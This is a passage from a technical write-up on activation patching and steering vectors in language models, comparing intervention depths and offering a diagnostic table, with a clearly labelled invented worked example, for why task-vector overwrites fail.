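An overwrite at about 40% of the depth did almost nothing, while one at about 70% closed most of the gap. On Llama, an overwrite halfway through the model already closed 68% of the gap. Shih and colleagues applied their matched patches at about 25% of the depth. If their word tasks depend on depth in a similar way, it would be unsurprising for patches that early to fail. The overwrite results come from tool choice, which is a different kind of task, so these depths are only a rough guide.

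The full difference also worked at its natural size. A write at a layer where the information is present can therefore work without being dozens of times larger than the natural change.

The steering direction captured only part of that information. At the 29 layers where the full difference closed at least a fifth of the gap, the steering direction accounted for 30 to 84% of the full effect. On Gemma at 61% depth, the steering direction alone closed 35% of the gap and the rest of the difference alone closed 20%, but together they closed 76%. Moving only one direction can therefore lose information that later layers use in combination with it. These figures come from 16 to 24 pairs of requests per model.

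A successful overwrite might transfer only the tool's name. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the components of the steering direction that directly raise the score of any tool's name. In the middle layers, the remaining vector, rescaled to the original length, caused 92 to 100% as many switches between tools as the full vector. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs switched. The same control could help distinguish a task from a finished answer in task vectors.

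Another limit of writing at the last layer was that it changed the scores for only one token. Everything after that token still depended on the unedited prompt. When the experimenters steered a weather request towards the tool "get_news", the model wrote "get", as it would have anyway, and completed the name as "get_weather". A correct first token is therefore not enough to show that the model's state was restored.

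### A diagnostic table

Someone whose overwrite has failed on a particular task can narrow down the reasons by running several interventions at the same layer. Let $h$ be the last token's activation in the receiving run, and $s_q$ the activation in a source run with the same query. Let $s_d$ and $h_d$ be the activations for a dummy query with and without examples, averaged over several dummies. The interventions are:

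- the dummy-query patch, $h' = s_d$
- the matched patch, $h' = s_q$
- the same difference added, $h' = h + (s_d - h_d)$
- a multi-layer write, which adds such differences at several layers, both at the last token and at the query's own tokens
- a random vector, $h' = h + r$, with $r$ as long as $s_d - h_d$

The table lists the accuracy that each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Dummy-query patch | Matched patch | Same difference added | Multi-layer write | Random vector |
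|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased: the overwrite removed something that the receiving run had computed | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| Never computed: the receiving run lacks a result that the model works out only when it knows the task | Low | High | Low | High if it reaches the query's tokens early enough | Low |
| Stored elsewhere: the last token does not hold the needed state at this layer | Low | Low | Low | High if it covers the right places | Low |
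| Wrong scale: the added vector has the right content but the wrong length | High | High | Low, but higher at another strength | Depends on the strength | Low |

The matched patch distinguishes the explanation that the state is stored elsewhere from the others, unless the layer is so late that the source activation already contains the answer. If both the dummy-query patch and the matched patch fail, the next step is to try later layers and other tokens. One would expect both patches to fail on Shih and colleagues' word tasks at layers 7 and 8, although they ran only the matched patch.

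Adding the difference between $s_d$ and $h_d$ to $h$ helps distinguish whether overwriting failed because it erased information about the current query or because the model never computed the result. The sum keeps the query-specific information in $h$, so it should succeed if erasure caused the failure. If the receiving run never started counting, the addition can't supply the count, because $s_d$ and $h_d$ contain nothing about the current query.

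Scale problems affect adding more than overwriting, because an overwrite keeps the source activation's length. But researchers sometimes also adjust the length of an inserted activation. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that ordinary patching raised the probability of the correct answer by 68.2 percentage points, while an injection with a constrained norm raised it by 41.8. An experimenter who suspects a scale problem can repeat the addition at several strengths, matching the random vector's length to the added vector's each time.

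A random vector is a weak control by itself, which is one more reason to include another task's function vector as a control. On Qwen, the random vector had less than a third of the effect of another task's vector, so using it alone would have hidden how unspecific the right task's vector was. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) builds a control closer to the original than an ordinary random vector by shuffling the coordinates of the real difference and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length and its mix of large and small coordinates.

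If such controls raise accuracy, the gain may come from disrupting the old activation, as it may have in the chain-of-thought experiments.

### One row with invented numbers

Suppose that a model counts colours correctly in 80% of 200 lists with examples in the prompt and in 10% without them. The following results are invented:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy-query patch | 30% | 29% |
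| Matched patch | 72% | 89% |
| Same difference added | 32% | 31% |
| Multi-layer write | 65% | 79% |
| Random vector | 11% | 1% |

The results are consistent with the receiving run never having computed the count. Adding activations scores only two points higher than overwriting them, which is within the noise for 200 lists, so there is no sign that overwriting erased anything useful. A scale problem is also unlikely, because the dummy-query patch would then still have high accuracy.

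The matched patch does well, so by this layer the last token's activations in the source run contain information about the actual list. In a counting task, this could be a partial count or the final number word, and the matched patch doesn't show which. The multi-layer write is more informative because its vectors come from dummy lists, so they can't contain the answer for the real one. When it succeeds on lists with different counts, the model must have done the counting itself after receiving information about the task.

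Repeating the multi-layer write without the list's own tokens would show where the model needs that information. A fall from 65% to about 30% would suggest that the model needs it at the list's tokens, while a result near 65% would suggest that the model needs it at the last token, across several layers.
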